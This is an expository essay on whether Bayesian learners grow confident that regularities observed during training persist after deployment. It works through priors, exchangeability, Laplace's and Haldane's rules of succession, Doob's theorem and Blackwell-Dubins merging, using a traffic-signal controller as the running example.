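# Do Bayesian learners grow confident that training regularities persist after deployment?

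## What does it mean to be confident that a regularity will persist?

A Bayesian learner holds degrees of belief that obey the axioms of probability and revises them by conditioning on what it observes. Philosophers and statisticians use such learners as models of ideal reasoning from experience, and hope to learn from them, among other things, how far past success supports trust in future success. This question is hardest when the future differs from the period in which the past successes were recorded. People usually gather data about a system during training and rely on the system later, during deployment, when conditions are seldom quite the same.

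A program controls the signals at a road junction. It receives the number of vehicles in each lane and forecasts whether the queues will clear within the next minute. During months of training, every forecast is correct. The city then installs the program, and a few weeks later a large shopping centre opens down the road. "Every forecast so far was correct" is a regularity, a pattern that holds in every observed case. Should an observer who watched the training and reasons according to probability theory be confident that the forecasts will stay correct? We call this observer the learner. It could be an engineer, a second program, or the controller assessing itself, because only the learner's probabilities matter here.

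### Prior, conditioning and posterior

A learner's prior is its probabilities before it sees the data, and its posterior is its probabilities after conditioning on the data. *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem* (de Canson, 2025) illustrates conditioning with a die. If a learner gives probability 1/3 to a six given that the number is even, it should give probability 1/3 to a six once it learns that the number is even. Conditioning eliminates the possibilities that conflict with the evidence and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest the same. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of H as P(H|E) = P(E|H) P(H) / P(E).

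Suppose the learner at the junction considers only two hypotheses. Either the controller is sound and always forecasts correctly, or it is flawed and gets each forecast right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability of 1/2. Ten correct forecasts in a row have probability 1 if the controller is sound and 0.9^10, about 0.35, if it is flawed. The posterior probability that the controller is sound is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.174), or about 0.74. After fifty correct forecasts, it is above 0.99. To find the probability that the next forecast is correct, the learner averages the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. After ten correct forecasts, this gives 0.74 × 1 + 0.26 × 0.9, or about 0.97.

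Both hypotheses assume that the controller behaves the same way before and after it is installed in the shopping centre, so repeating this arithmetic can't show whether it does.

### Training and deployment as one sequence

If we write 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for an error, a complete history of the controller is an infinite string of ones and zeros, and the learner's beliefs are a single probability measure over all such strings. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) builds this measure from a function μ on finite strings that gives the empty string probability 1 and satisfies μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x) for every finite string x. A prediction is a ratio of two values of μ. For the learner with two hypotheses, a run of n successes has the value 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^n, so the probability of another success after ten is the value for eleven successes divided by the value for ten, which is again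 about 0.97.

One can also start with a rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation after every possible past, and multiply the predictions together: p(x1) p(x2|x1) p(x3|x1,x2), and so on. Fortini and Petrone (2024) explain in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that exactly one measure over infinite sequences fits the rule. The predictions describe how the learner's information grows, and Fortini and Petrone warn against reading them as a description of the mechanism that produces the data. If the learner sees more than success and failure (vehicle counts, the weather, whether the program is now in use), the strings need a larger alphabet but the construction stays the same.

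In this notation, training covers x1 to xn, and deployment begins at x(n+1). The prior already determines what the learner will believe about deployment after any possible training record. Training eliminates the histories that don't begin with the observed record and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

Such a measure need not treat the two stretches alike. For that reason, *distributional shifts*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, holds that a "shift" is not strictly meaningful for a learner with a broad enough prior over whole sequences. Its example is Solomonoff induction, which spreads its prior over computable processes. It never assumes that all observations come from one distribution, so it has no such assumption that could fail. The entry rightly adds that the two periods still differ, whether or not we call the difference a shift. Wrong answers do little harm in training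 but may do a great deal in use, and a hypothesis in the prior may depend on that difference.

### Three claims of persistence

"The regularity will persist" can mean at least three things. The next-case claim is that the next case will fit the regularity, given that it arises in much the same way as the earlier ones. The same-kind claim is that all later cases that arise in this way will fit it. The changed-conditions claim is that cases that arise under the new conditions of deployment will fit it.

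A learner can be very confident of the next case and certain that the same-kind claim is false. Suppose it believes that every forecast has the same unknown chance of being right, and spreads its prior evenly over all values of that chance between 0 and 1. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* gives the resulting prediction, which goes back to Laplace. After N cases of which k conformed, the probability that the next one conforms is (k + 1) / (N + 2). After a hundred successes out of a hundred, this is 101/102, or about 0.99. But the probability that the next m cases all conform is 101 / (101 + m), which is about one half for the next hundred cases and one in a hundred for the next ten thousand. It tends to zero as m grows, so the learner is certain that an error will come eventually. The learner with two hypotheses grows confident of both the next case and the same-kind claim, but only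 because it gave an exceptionless rule a prior probability of one half.

The changed-conditions claim is about different conditions from the other claims, rather than being a stronger or weaker claim about the same ones. Hume's standard example of an inductive inference concerns bread "of a particular appearance", in Henderson's wording, and someone who accepts that all such bread nourishes has not accepted anything about bread that looks different. Similarly, the learner may be nearly sure that the controller will never err in traffic like that of the training months, but have no firm opinion about how it will handle the crowds on a shopping Saturday.

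A learner's confidence in any of these claims is determined by its probability measure, but whether the learner is correct also depends on what happens. Two learners with identical records and identical posteriors can be equally confident, yet one can be right and the other wrong because one learner's junction changes and the other's does not.

Certainty of eventually being correct is a separate kind of confidence, and a learner can have it while being badly wrong. Schwarz, in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, describes a learner that gives equal probability to every possible sequence of black and white ravens. After a hundred black ravens, it still gives the next one an even chance of being white, because the two continuations started out equally probable and remain so. If we extend the example to an endless sequence, the law of large numbers implies that the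 learner's own measure gives probability 1 to the proportion of black ravens settling at one half. The learner is therefore certain that its forecast of one half will match the long-run frequency, and no run of black ravens, however long, changes that. If every raven is in fact black, the forecast is off by one half at every step.

An event happens "almost surely" when it has probability 1 under a stated measure. The phrase appears in the convergence theorems of Doob and of Blackwell and Dubins, which people often cite as proof that evidence makes Bayesians both confident and right. Whether the theorems support that claim depends largely on whose measure assigns the probability 1.

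### Distribution shift

Machine learning ordinarily assumes that observations are independent and come from one distribution (the IID assumption). *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) treats dataset shift as a violation of this assumption in which the distribution changes between observations. Here, a distribution shift means a difference between the process that produced the training data and the one that produces data in deployment.

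Let X be the input (the vehicle counts) and Y the outcome (whether the queues clear). Their joint probability factors as P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X), and either factor can change. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), on models that predict students' answers, sorts shifts in this way. In covariate shift P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. In concept drift, which other writers call concept shift, the rule P(Y|X) itself changes. (A further type, label shift, alters how often each outcome occurs but leaves P(X|Y) alone.)

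Both main forms of shift, covariate and concept, can occur at a junction. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives an example of covariate shift in which a change in traffic volume moves the lane counts away from those in training. Under concept shift, the counts may look familiar while the traffic develops quite differently over the next few minutes, perhaps because drivers now turn off towards the shopping centre. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) describes covariate shift in terms of a sequence whose inputs follow one distribution up to a changepoint and another after it, while the rule from inputs to outcomes stays the same.

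The regularity can fail even if the underlying rule stays the same. Suppose the controller is always right in light traffic and right 60 per cent of the time in heavy traffic, and the training months had only light traffic. Its training record is then perfect. If half the hours in deployment have heavy traffic, its accuracy falls to 80 per cent, although queues form and clear by the same rule as before. Accuracy falls because the controller does not always fit the rule in heavy traffic, which training never tested.

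The two forms also cannot be cleanly separated in that region. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the training distribution fixes P(Y|X) only for inputs that it can produce. Elsewhere the conditional probability is arbitrary, so the question of whether "the rule" changed there has no definite answer. They instead pair training inputs with deployment inputs, mostly near neighbours, and compare the outcome distributions across each pair. This yields a well-defined quantity, but it depends on a choice about which inputs count as near.

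In the classical Bayesian set-up, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes it, the inputs are fixed quantities and the prior is over the parameters of the rule relating inputs to outputs. Seeing an unusual input therefore does not change the posterior over those parameters. The paper infers that predictive uncertainty stays the same too. That seems too strong, because the prediction at an unusual input averages over rules that may disagree there, so it can be suitably uncertain. But how uncertain it is depends on which rules the modeller included, and the input's being unusual adds no uncertainty by itself.

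### Exchangeability

Laplace's learner assumed that the chance of success was the same in every case. The statistician Bruno de Finetti stated that assumption without referring to chances. A learner's probabilities are exchangeable if changing the order of the observations doesn't change their joint probability. For an exchangeable learner, a hundred correct forecasts followed by an error is as probable as an error followed by a hundred correct forecasts. A learner who suspects that errors will become more likely when the shopping centre opens gives a higher probability to the sequence with the late error, and so is not exchangeable.

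De Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence has the same probabilities as one generated by drawing a distribution F from a prior and then drawing every observation independently from F. A learner that treats its data as exchangeable may be uncertain which F generates them, but it is certain that the same F generates every case. If the observations are pairs of input and outcome, F fixes both P(X) and P(Y|X). A learner that assumes exchangeability across training and deployment has therefore ruled out a shift in either one before seeing any data. However, a sequence can fail to be exchangeable even when the process that generates it never changes, as is typical of time series in which each value depends on the one before.

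Fortini and Petrone stress that exchangeability, for de Finetti, expresses the learner's information and is not a physical property of the sequence. An urn, for example, has a fixed composition that nobody drew at random, but the learner reasons as if someone had. Such a judgement can still mislead the learner. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, observe that deployment often violates exchangeability, for instance when the data drift over time. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) lists covariate shift among the violations and calls exchangeability a strong condition, though weaker than IID.

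Exchangeability also depends on how the learner describes the cases. Schwarz adapts a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's. In his version, a raven is "blight" if it is one of the first hundred and black, or a later one and white. A learner can have coherent probabilities that are exchangeable over blight and its opposite, and a prior that lets it learn from frequencies. After a hundred blight ravens, this learner will expect the next one to be blight, and therefore white. If we replace "one of the first hundred" with "seen in training", the same construction describes a learner that takes a perfect training record as evidence of failure in deployment.

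Weaker symmetry assumptions allow for a shift between training and deployment. A learner can treat the order of observations as irrelevant within training and within deployment but not across the boundary, which is a form of partial exchangeability. How much it then learns about deployment from the training data depends on how its prior relates the two groups.

### Hume's problem

In 1739, David Hume asked what justifies expecting past regularities to continue. Such inferences seem to rest on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume held that no purely logical argument can establish this principle, since "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". An argument from experience would be circular, because it would have to assume that experience is a guide to the unobserved. Henderson remarks that exchangeability is a natural formal version of Hume's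 principle, which makes it clear that the principle enters a Bayesian calculation through the prior. Bayesians usually accept this. As Sterkenburg summarises their position, rationality requires coherence and conditioning, the prior expresses inductive assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely, and induction is justified only relative to those assumptions.

Schwarz calls the reply capitulation, because it cannot explain what is wrong with a coherent person who has seen all the evidence and is confident that the sun will explode before tomorrow. De Canson objects to the rule the reply relies on. To tell a learner which posterior to adopt, the rule has to say that anyone with a given prior ought to hold a particular posterior. If it only banned combining that prior with any other posterior, the learner could give up the prior instead. De Canson argues that the stronger rule cannot be justified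 independently of a justification of the prior, which the reply hoped to do without. Whichever side is right, the engineer at the junction needs a prior that links the periods before and after the shopping centre opens for the months of correct forecasts to support trust afterwards, and the forecasts alone do not supply that link.

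## When does repeated confirmation make a Bayesian learner confident?

A learner that starts by giving a regularity some positive probability will become nearly certain of it if the successes go on long enough. Let H be the hypothesis that all cases conform to the regularity, and let E_n be the event that the first n cases conform. H implies E_n, so P(E_n|H) = 1 and Bayes' rule reduces to

P(H|E_n) = P(H) / P(E_n).

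A run of n + 1 successes contains a run of n, so P(E_n) never increases with n, and the posterior of H never falls. It rises with each success that the learner was not already certain to see. The learner at the junction gave a sound controller probability 1/2 and ten successes probability 0.674, so its posterior for a sound controller after ten successes is 0.5 / 0.674, or about 0.74, as calculated earlier.

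If H is false, the first failure occurs at case 1, case 2 or some later case. These alternatives are mutually exclusive, so by countable additivity their probabilities sum to 1 − P(H). After n successes, only the alternatives with a first failure later than n remain possible. Their total prior probability is the tail of a convergent series, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so P(E_n) falls towards P(H) and the posterior of H tends to 1.

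Finite additivity alone doesn't support this last step. It allows a learner to give H probability 1/2 and the other half to "a failure will come at some point", while giving each particular date for the first failure probability 0. No run of successes then removes any probability from the alternatives, so the posterior of H stays at 1/2. The learner is certain of each next case but never more than half confident that all cases will conform. However, convergence may not require full countable additivity. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) proves that, within one family of measures, a restricted condition on the times at which events first occur is enough for posteriors to converge to the truth almost surely.

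### Uniform and mixed priors

It is easy to choose a prior with P(H) = 0 without noticing. Laplace's learner has such a prior, which is uniform over the unknown chance of success, θ. Its probability for n successes in a row is the average of θ^n over the interval from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). Ratios of these values give its probability, after n successes, that the next case will succeed, (n + 1)/(n + 2), and that the next m cases all will, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). As we saw, this learner is certain that an error will come, so its posterior for H is 0 after any number of successes. The prior probability of H is also 0, because H requires θ to be exactly 1 and a uniform prior gives any single point probability 0.

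Laplace applied his rule to 1,826,213 days of recorded history and put the odds on another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1. Zabell (1989) calculates in *The Rule of Succession* that the same reasoning gives a probability of only 0.56 that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan accepted such results and held that no finite amount of experience makes a law without exceptions probable. Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist who wrote on probability, thought the figures were too low to match what anyone actually believes.

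The philosopher C. D. Broad found the same difficulty in a finite case in 1918. If an urn holds N balls and every number of black balls from 0 to N is equally likely, then after n draws, all black, the probability that all N are black is (n + 1)/(N + 1). This is small unless the sample is a large part of the urn. Zabell traces the difficulty to the seemingly neutral prior, which gives "all black" a probability of only 1/(N + 1) before any draws.

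Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed giving the general law a separate share of the prior. J. B. S. Haldane, the biologist, turned this idea into a definite rule in 1932, which Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, reconstruct. Half the prior goes to H and half to Laplace's uniform mixture. The probability of n successes is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(n + 1), or (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), and dividing P(H) = 1/2 by it gives

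P(H|E_n) = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

Under the mixed prior, the probability that every future case conforms is 0.917 after ten successes and 0.999 after a thousand. Laplace's rule gives the same values for the next case alone. For that case, the mixed prior gives 1 − 1/(n + 2)^2 after n successes.

| Probability after n successes | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, next case | 0.917 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
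| Uniform prior, next 1,000 cases | 0.011 | 0.092 | 0.500 |
| Uniform prior, all future cases | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed prior, next case | 0.993 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
| Mixed prior, next 1,000 cases | 0.918 | 0.991 | 0.9995 |
| Mixed prior, all future cases | 0.917 | 0.990 | 0.999 |

Both learners become nearly certain of the next case, but their remaining doubt shrinks at different rates. P(E_n) is the product of the learner's next-case probabilities up to n. Its limit is above zero only if the doubts, meaning one minus each of those probabilities, have a finite sum. Laplace's doubts are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so the product falls to zero. With the mixed prior, the doubts are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 0.64. The product 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × ... converges to exactly 1/2, the prior probability of H.

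A learner that gives H a positive prior will eventually become confident in it, but this may take a very long time. Against the uniform alternative, n successes multiply the odds on H by n + 1. A learner that gives H a prior probability of one in a million therefore needs about a million successes to reach even odds, and about 99 million to reach a probability of 0.99. The choice of alternatives matters as much as the starting odds. Wagenmakers and colleagues also consider alternatives that favour high success rates, with a prior density for θ proportional to θ^(α − 1). The multiplier then drops to n/α + 1. If α is 100, so that the alternatives have an average success rate of about 99 per cent, a hundred successes only double the odds on H. The odds grow slowly because an almost perfectly reliable controller produces nearly the same record as a perfect one.

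Zabell argues that withholding an initial share of probability from H is no more neutral than granting one, since a prior of zero amounts to certainty that the law is false. That is a good argument against zero, but it does not settle whether the share should be a half or a millionth. The economist F. Y. Edgeworth remarked in 1922 that the initial probability must come from "some other source than the instances examined".

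Counting successes also requires judging which cases belong together. Wagenmakers and colleagues apply Haldane's rule to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which computers have verified up to 4 × 10^18. They conclude that even if the conjecture is false, it very probably holds for a particular unchecked number such as 10^(10^100). This calculation treats the checked numbers and the enormous one as exchangeable, although every checked number is tiny by comparison. Someone who suspects that very large numbers behave differently can therefore reject the conclusion without disputing the arithmetic.

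### Confirming cases that lower confidence

In the proof above, the learner observed only whether each case conformed to the law. Observations usually contain more detail, and that detail can make a conforming case count against the law. Many philosophers have accepted Nicod's criterion, the principle that observing an F that is G always raises the probability that all Fs are G. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, argue that Bayesians should reject it.

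The statistician I. J. Good gave a counterexample to the idea that seeing a black raven always supports "all ravens are black". One possible world contains 100 black ravens and a million other birds. A second contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random turns out to be a black raven, which is about ten times as likely in the second world as in the first. A learner that began with equal probabilities for the two worlds should therefore lower its probability for "all ravens are black" from 0.5 to about 0.09.

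Something similar can happen at the junction. Suppose the learner thinks the controller is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound controller is always right, while a flawed one is always right in light traffic and right half the time in heavy traffic. The learner also believes that engineers test sound controllers mostly at busy junctions and flawed ones mostly at quiet ones, so that traffic is light in 30 per cent of a sound controller's test cases and 80 per cent of a flawed one's. If the learner hears only that the first forecast was correct, its probability that the controller is sound rises from 0.5 to 0.53. If it also hears that traffic was light, the probability falls to 0.27, and if it hears instead that traffic was heavy, it rises to 0.875.

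None of this conflicts with the formula P(H)/P(E_n). An observation raises the probability of H exactly when H makes the observation more probable than the learner already thought it was. In the elementary result, H gives the observation probability 1, so the observation cannot lower the probability of H. In the raven and traffic examples, H does not guarantee the observation. Seeing a black raven also rules out possibilities in which H was true and the bird was something else, and if those made up a large enough share of H's probability, the probability of H falls.

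Leike and Hutter construct a case of this kind. The learner gives probability 1/2 to an endless sequence of things that are neither black nor ravens, 1/4 to an endless sequence of black ravens, and almost 1/4 to one black raven followed by non-black ravens forever. It spreads the tiny remainder over all computable possibilities. Its probability for "all ravens are black" starts at about 75 per cent. The first observation is a black raven. This rules out the endless sequence of things that are neither black nor ravens, the most probable hypothesis consistent with the law, and the law's probability drops to about one half.

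Their theorems extend this to Solomonoff induction in general. At some step in any computable sequence that obeys the law and contains infinitely many observations other than black ravens, seeing a black raven instead of the actual observation would have lowered the learner's probability for the law. This result does not apply if the record has only two symbols, for black and non-black ravens, because the only alternative to a black raven would then refute the law.

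They also prove that under Solomonoff's original prior, the probability of the law falls infinitely often even when every observation is a black raven. This is consistent with the elementary result because the two results concern different hypotheses. Solomonoff's original prior reserves some probability for sequences that stop, and Leike and Hutter count a sequence that stops without a non-black raven as obeying the law. Each new observation eliminates the law-abiding sequences that would have stopped just before it. If the prior is normalised so that sequences never stop, the law's probability falls only finitely many times on any computable law-abiding sequence.

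In both versions, the probability of the law still tends to 1 if a computable process that obeys it generates the data. But the remaining doubt shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero, because there are always short programs that obey the law up to some huge but easily described step and then break it. The learner can't rule these programs out until that step has passed.

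### Martingales and Lévy's law

A coherent learner's confidence can fall as well as rise, but it doesn't wander forever, because the learner's current probability equals its expectation of its later probability. For example, Haldane's mixed prior gives H probability 1/2 before any data. The learner gives the first case a 3/4 probability of succeeding, which would raise the probability of H to 2/3, and a 1/4 probability of failing, which would lower it to 0. The average of the two outcomes is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Successes raise the learner's confidence, but before seeing them it can't expect its confidence to go up on average.

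A betting argument shows that such a sequence must converge. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if some event A occurs, and its price always equals the learner's current probability for A. A trader buys the ticket whenever the price is below 0.4 and sells it whenever the price is above 0.6. Each round trip earns at least 0.2, and an unsold ticket can lose at most 0.4. But under the learner's own probabilities, the trader's expected profit is zero. The expected number of round trips is therefore at most two, so the learner must assign probability 0 to the price swinging endlessly between below 0.4 and above 0.6. The same argument applies to every other pair of thresholds, so the price converges with probability 1.

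The mathematician Paul Lévy identified the limit of the learner's probability for any event A whose truth the complete infinite sequence of observations would determine. Lévy's zero-one law states that this probability almost surely tends to 1 if A is true and to 0 if A is false. *Levy's zero-one law in game-theoretic probability* (2009) translates his French description of the only exceptions as "cases that have probability zero". The proof again uses countable additivity, which ensures that events determined by finitely many observations can approximate any event about the whole sequence as closely as one likes.

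The law covers much more than exceptionless regularities. "The controller will make only finitely many errors" and "its long-run error rate is below one per cent" are both events of the required kind, although no finite record could prove or refute either. It also covers the richer records in which a conforming case can count against H. If P(H) is positive and H is true, the learner's probability for H may fall many times, but it will tend to 1 except on a set of sequences to which the learner gives probability 0.

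Laplace's learner shows how much that exception can matter. Suppose it watches a controller that never errs. H is true, but the learner gives H probability 0 at every step, so its probability for H does not approach the truth. This is consistent with Lévy's law, because the endless run of successes is a single sequence to which this learner gave probability 0 from the start. The theorem guarantees only that such exceptions have total probability 0 and does not identify them. For several classes of quantities that a computer can approximate, *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024) shows that convergence succeeds on exactly the sequences that are random, in a precise computational sense, relative to the learner's measure.

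### Doob's consistency theorem

Statisticians more often want to know the process behind the data than the truth about one event, and Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem addresses this problem. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full statement and proof. Each value of a parameter θ determines a distribution P_θ for a single observation, and the learner has a prior over θ. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from the same P_θ and that different values of θ give different distributions (identifiability), along with some mild technical conditions. Under these assumptions, the posterior is consistent on a set of parameter values with prior probability 1. This means that if the true value θ lies in the set, the posterior probability of any neighbourhood of θ, however small, tends to 1 as observations accumulate, with P_θ-probability 1.

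The proof has three steps. First, the posterior probability that θ lies in a given region is a martingale, so it converges to the probability the learner would assign after seeing the entire infinite sequence. Second, the entire sequence determines θ, because the observed frequencies converge to those of P_θ by the law of large numbers, and identifiability ensures that only one θ fits them. The limit is therefore 1 if the region contains the true value and 0 if it doesn't. Third, this convergence has probability 1 under the learner's joint measure over parameters and data. That probability is an average, weighted by the prior, of the probability of convergence under each θ, so convergence must have probability 1 for almost every θ, as judged by the prior. Most of Miller's work is in the second step, showing that the rule for reading θ off the sequence is mathematically well behaved.

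Both assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to deployment. If two controllers would behave identically in every case the learner observes, identifiability fails and no amount of this data will distinguish them. The assumption that all observations come from one P_θ also excludes distribution shift.

A learner can also be consistent about θ without becoming confident in the regularity. Suppose the controller is perfect, so θ = 1, and the learner has Laplace's uniform prior. As successes accumulate, the learner becomes nearly certain that θ lies within any given margin of 1, say 0.001, so it is consistent at θ = 1 by the usual definition. Yet it remains certain that an error will eventually occur, because its posterior puts all its probability on values below 1, and each of those values leads to an error sooner or later.

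### What "almost surely" leaves out

In Lévy's law, "almost surely" refers to the learner's own probability measure. In Doob's theorem the data follow P_θ, but the prior determines which values of θ the guarantee covers. The theorems therefore show that the learner is certain it will converge to the truth. Whether it actually converges depends on whether the true process is among the exceptions. The philosopher Gordon Belot has criticised the learner's certainty as excessive. The online notebook *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* (2008) calls the subjective result less reassuring than one might wish. It adds that proofs of convergence under the true distribution usually need assumptions that would make non-Bayesian methods converge as well.

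*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the extreme example of a learner whose prior puts all its probability on θ = 0, although θ could be any real number. The learner never changes its mind, and it is wrong unless θ happens to be 0. This doesn't contradict Doob's theorem, because all the other real numbers together have prior probability 0.

Miller replies that a badly chosen prior is a poor reason to dismiss the theorem. If finitely many numbers describe the process and the prior has a positive density everywhere, the exceptions form a set of volume zero, which is small regardless of the learner's beliefs. He grants that the theorem cannot show whether a particular parameter value is an exception, and that the defence weakens when the parameter has infinitely many dimensions, because the exceptions can then form a very large set even under a prior that looks sensible.

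Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, describe when a Bayesian learner is consistent. For repeated tosses of a coin, a learner is consistent at the true chance of heads if its prior gives positive probability to every open interval around it. The same is true for any experiment with finitely many outcomes, such as rolling a die. This condition is not enough when the outcome can be any positive whole number. In 1963, Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, yet the posterior converges to a different distribution, so the learner grows more and more confident in something false.

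Such failures are in one sense typical. Freedman also proved that the pairs of true distribution and prior for which learning succeeds form a "first category" set. This means that countably many sets cover it, each so sparse that every open region contains a smaller open region free of it. Topologists regard first-category sets as negligible, much as probability theorists regard sets of probability 0, but a set can be negligible in one sense while its complement is negligible in the other. For example, for each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, open intervals of total length less than 1/k can cover all the fractions between 0 and 1. The points that lie in every one of these covers have total length 0, yet the remaining points between 0 and 1 form a first-category set. Doob's result that a learner succeeds with prior probability 1 is therefore compatible with Freedman's result that success is topologically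 rare.

Diaconis and Freedman showed that priors recommended by working Bayesians can fail too. In one example, a statistician wants to find the centre of a symmetric distribution from measurements with random errors. The error distribution is also unknown, so the statistician gives it a standard, very flexible prior (a Dirichlet prior, here built around the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution). For some true error distributions with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate never settles on the centre. With a large sample, it is about equally likely to be near a certain point on one side of the centre or the matching point on the other. The mean or median of the same data would converge to the centre. The Bayesian estimate fails because, as data accumulate, it behaves as if the errors followed the Cauchy distribution, and a Cauchy curve fits such data best when placed off centre.

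How serious this is depends partly on how firmly the learner holds its prior. Diaconis and Freedman accept that a statistician who really has a sharp prior should use it, and that failure on a set of prior probability zero is then "an irrelevant nuisance". They are criticizing the more common practice of starting with a rough opinion and filling in the details for mathematical convenience. The data will overwhelm those details in problems with few dimensions, but in problems with many dimensions the details can determine the result however much data comes in. Diaconis and Freedman expect, but have not proved, that this will also happen in large finite samples.

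They suggest testing a prior before relying on it by generating imaginary data from a process that seems possible, computing the posterior, and seeing whether the result is acceptable. This check does not require knowing the truth. In the measurement example, it would show the estimate swinging from side to side and prompt a change of prior. When the outcomes are whole numbers, as in many problems, a small change is enough, because priors that are consistent everywhere can approximate any prior as closely as desired. But the check covers only processes that someone thinks to simulate.

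## When do Bayesian predictions about the whole future come to agree with the truth?

Doob's theorem requires all observations to come from one distribution, so it does not apply to a learner whose surroundings change. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a theorem without this requirement. It gives a condition under which the forecasts of two probability measures over complete histories converge as both measures are updated on the same growing record. We write P for the learner's measure and Q for the measure of the process that produces the data.

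The condition is that the learner's distribution P dominates the true distribution Q, which means that every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P. This is also called absolute continuity of Q with respect to P. The learner may think such an event extremely unlikely, but must not give it probability 0.

After n observations, the distance between the two forecasts is

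d_n = sup_A |P(A | x1, ..., xn) − Q(A | x1, ..., xn)|,

where A ranges over all events in the infinite future and "sup" means, in effect, the largest difference. This quantity, the total variation distance, is 0 if the forecasts agree about everything and 1 if they are as far apart as probabilities can be. When d_n is small, the learner's probabilities are close to the true ones for the next case, for the number of errors in the next million cases, and for whether the errors will ever stop.

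The theorem, as stated in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, is that if P dominates Q, then d_n tends to 0 with probability 1 under Q. This convergence is called strong merging. Both measures must be countably additive.

Convergence here has probability 1 under the true process, rather than under the learner's own measure as in Lévy's law, so the theorem supports a claim about correctness as well as confidence. But it assumes that the learner's measure dominates the true process, which no finite record can confirm. A learner that gives positive probability to every finite record dominates every process over the first n observations, for any n, but may still give probability 0 to some infinite pattern that the true process is certain to produce.

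### The proof

The proof uses the likelihood ratio Z_n, the probability of the first n observations under Q divided by their probability under P. If the observations followed P, this ratio would be a martingale. Each possible next observation x has probability P(x|past) and multiplies the ratio by Q(x|past)/P(x|past), so the average multiplier is the sum of the values Q(x|past), which is 1. Since the ratio is also never negative, the betting argument used earlier for posterior probabilities shows that it converges to a limit Z with P-probability 1. Because P dominates Q, the probability of any event A under Q is the integral of Z over A with respect to P.

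QuantEcon derives a formula that connects the ratio to the distance between the forecasts:

d_n = E_P(|Z − Z_n| given x1, ..., xn) / (2 Z_n).

The forecasts therefore differ only to the extent that the learner expects the likelihood ratio to change further. The numerator tends to 0 because the ratio converges. Rare, enormous values of Z could invalidate this step, so the proof caps Z at a large number and handles the excess separately. The denominator could be a problem only if Z were 0, which has probability 0 under Q because the average of Z over the cases where Z is 0 is 0. The distance therefore tends to 0 with Q-probability 1.

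Haldane's learner, which gives half its prior to an exceptionless law, illustrates the proof. Suppose the controller at the road junction never errs. The true probability of n successes is then 1, and the learner's is (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), so the likelihood ratio is 2(n + 1)/(n + 2), which rises from 1 towards 2. After n successes, the learner gives endless success probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). The true probability is 1, so the learner's distance from the truth, d_n, is 1/(n + 2). For Laplace's learner, which has a uniform prior, the likelihood ratio is n + 1, which grows without bound. This learner gives endless success probability 0 at every stage, so its distance from the truth stays at 1.

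### Agreement with another learner and agreement with the truth

*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) describes two ways to read the theorem. If Q is the true process, a learner that dominates it will eventually forecast accurately. If Q is a second learner's measure, the theorem concerns consensus, and the second learner is certain that the first learner's forecasts will approach its own. For both to be certain of this, each must dominate the other.

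Bayesians often use the second reading to answer the complaint that priors are subjective, since the effect of different priors fades as shared evidence accumulates. But learners can come to agree with each other about the whole future without ever agreeing with the truth about it. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic and an optimist watching the same coin, whose true chance of heads is 0.65. The sceptic initially gives heads a probability of 1/9 and the optimist 8/9. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about 0.01, and the distance between their forecasts of the whole future has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. Yet each learner's distance from the true process is exactly 1 after any number of tosses, because both spread their priors smoothly over all possible chances of heads, which gives the exact value 0.65 probability 0.

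### Shifts, and the date of agreement

The theorem doesn't require observations to be independent or the process to be stationary, meaning that its probabilities stay the same over time. The chance of an error may depend on the entire past, on the calendar, or on whether the city has installed the program. The forecasts therefore still merge after a distribution shift if the learner's measure dominates the true process with the shift included.

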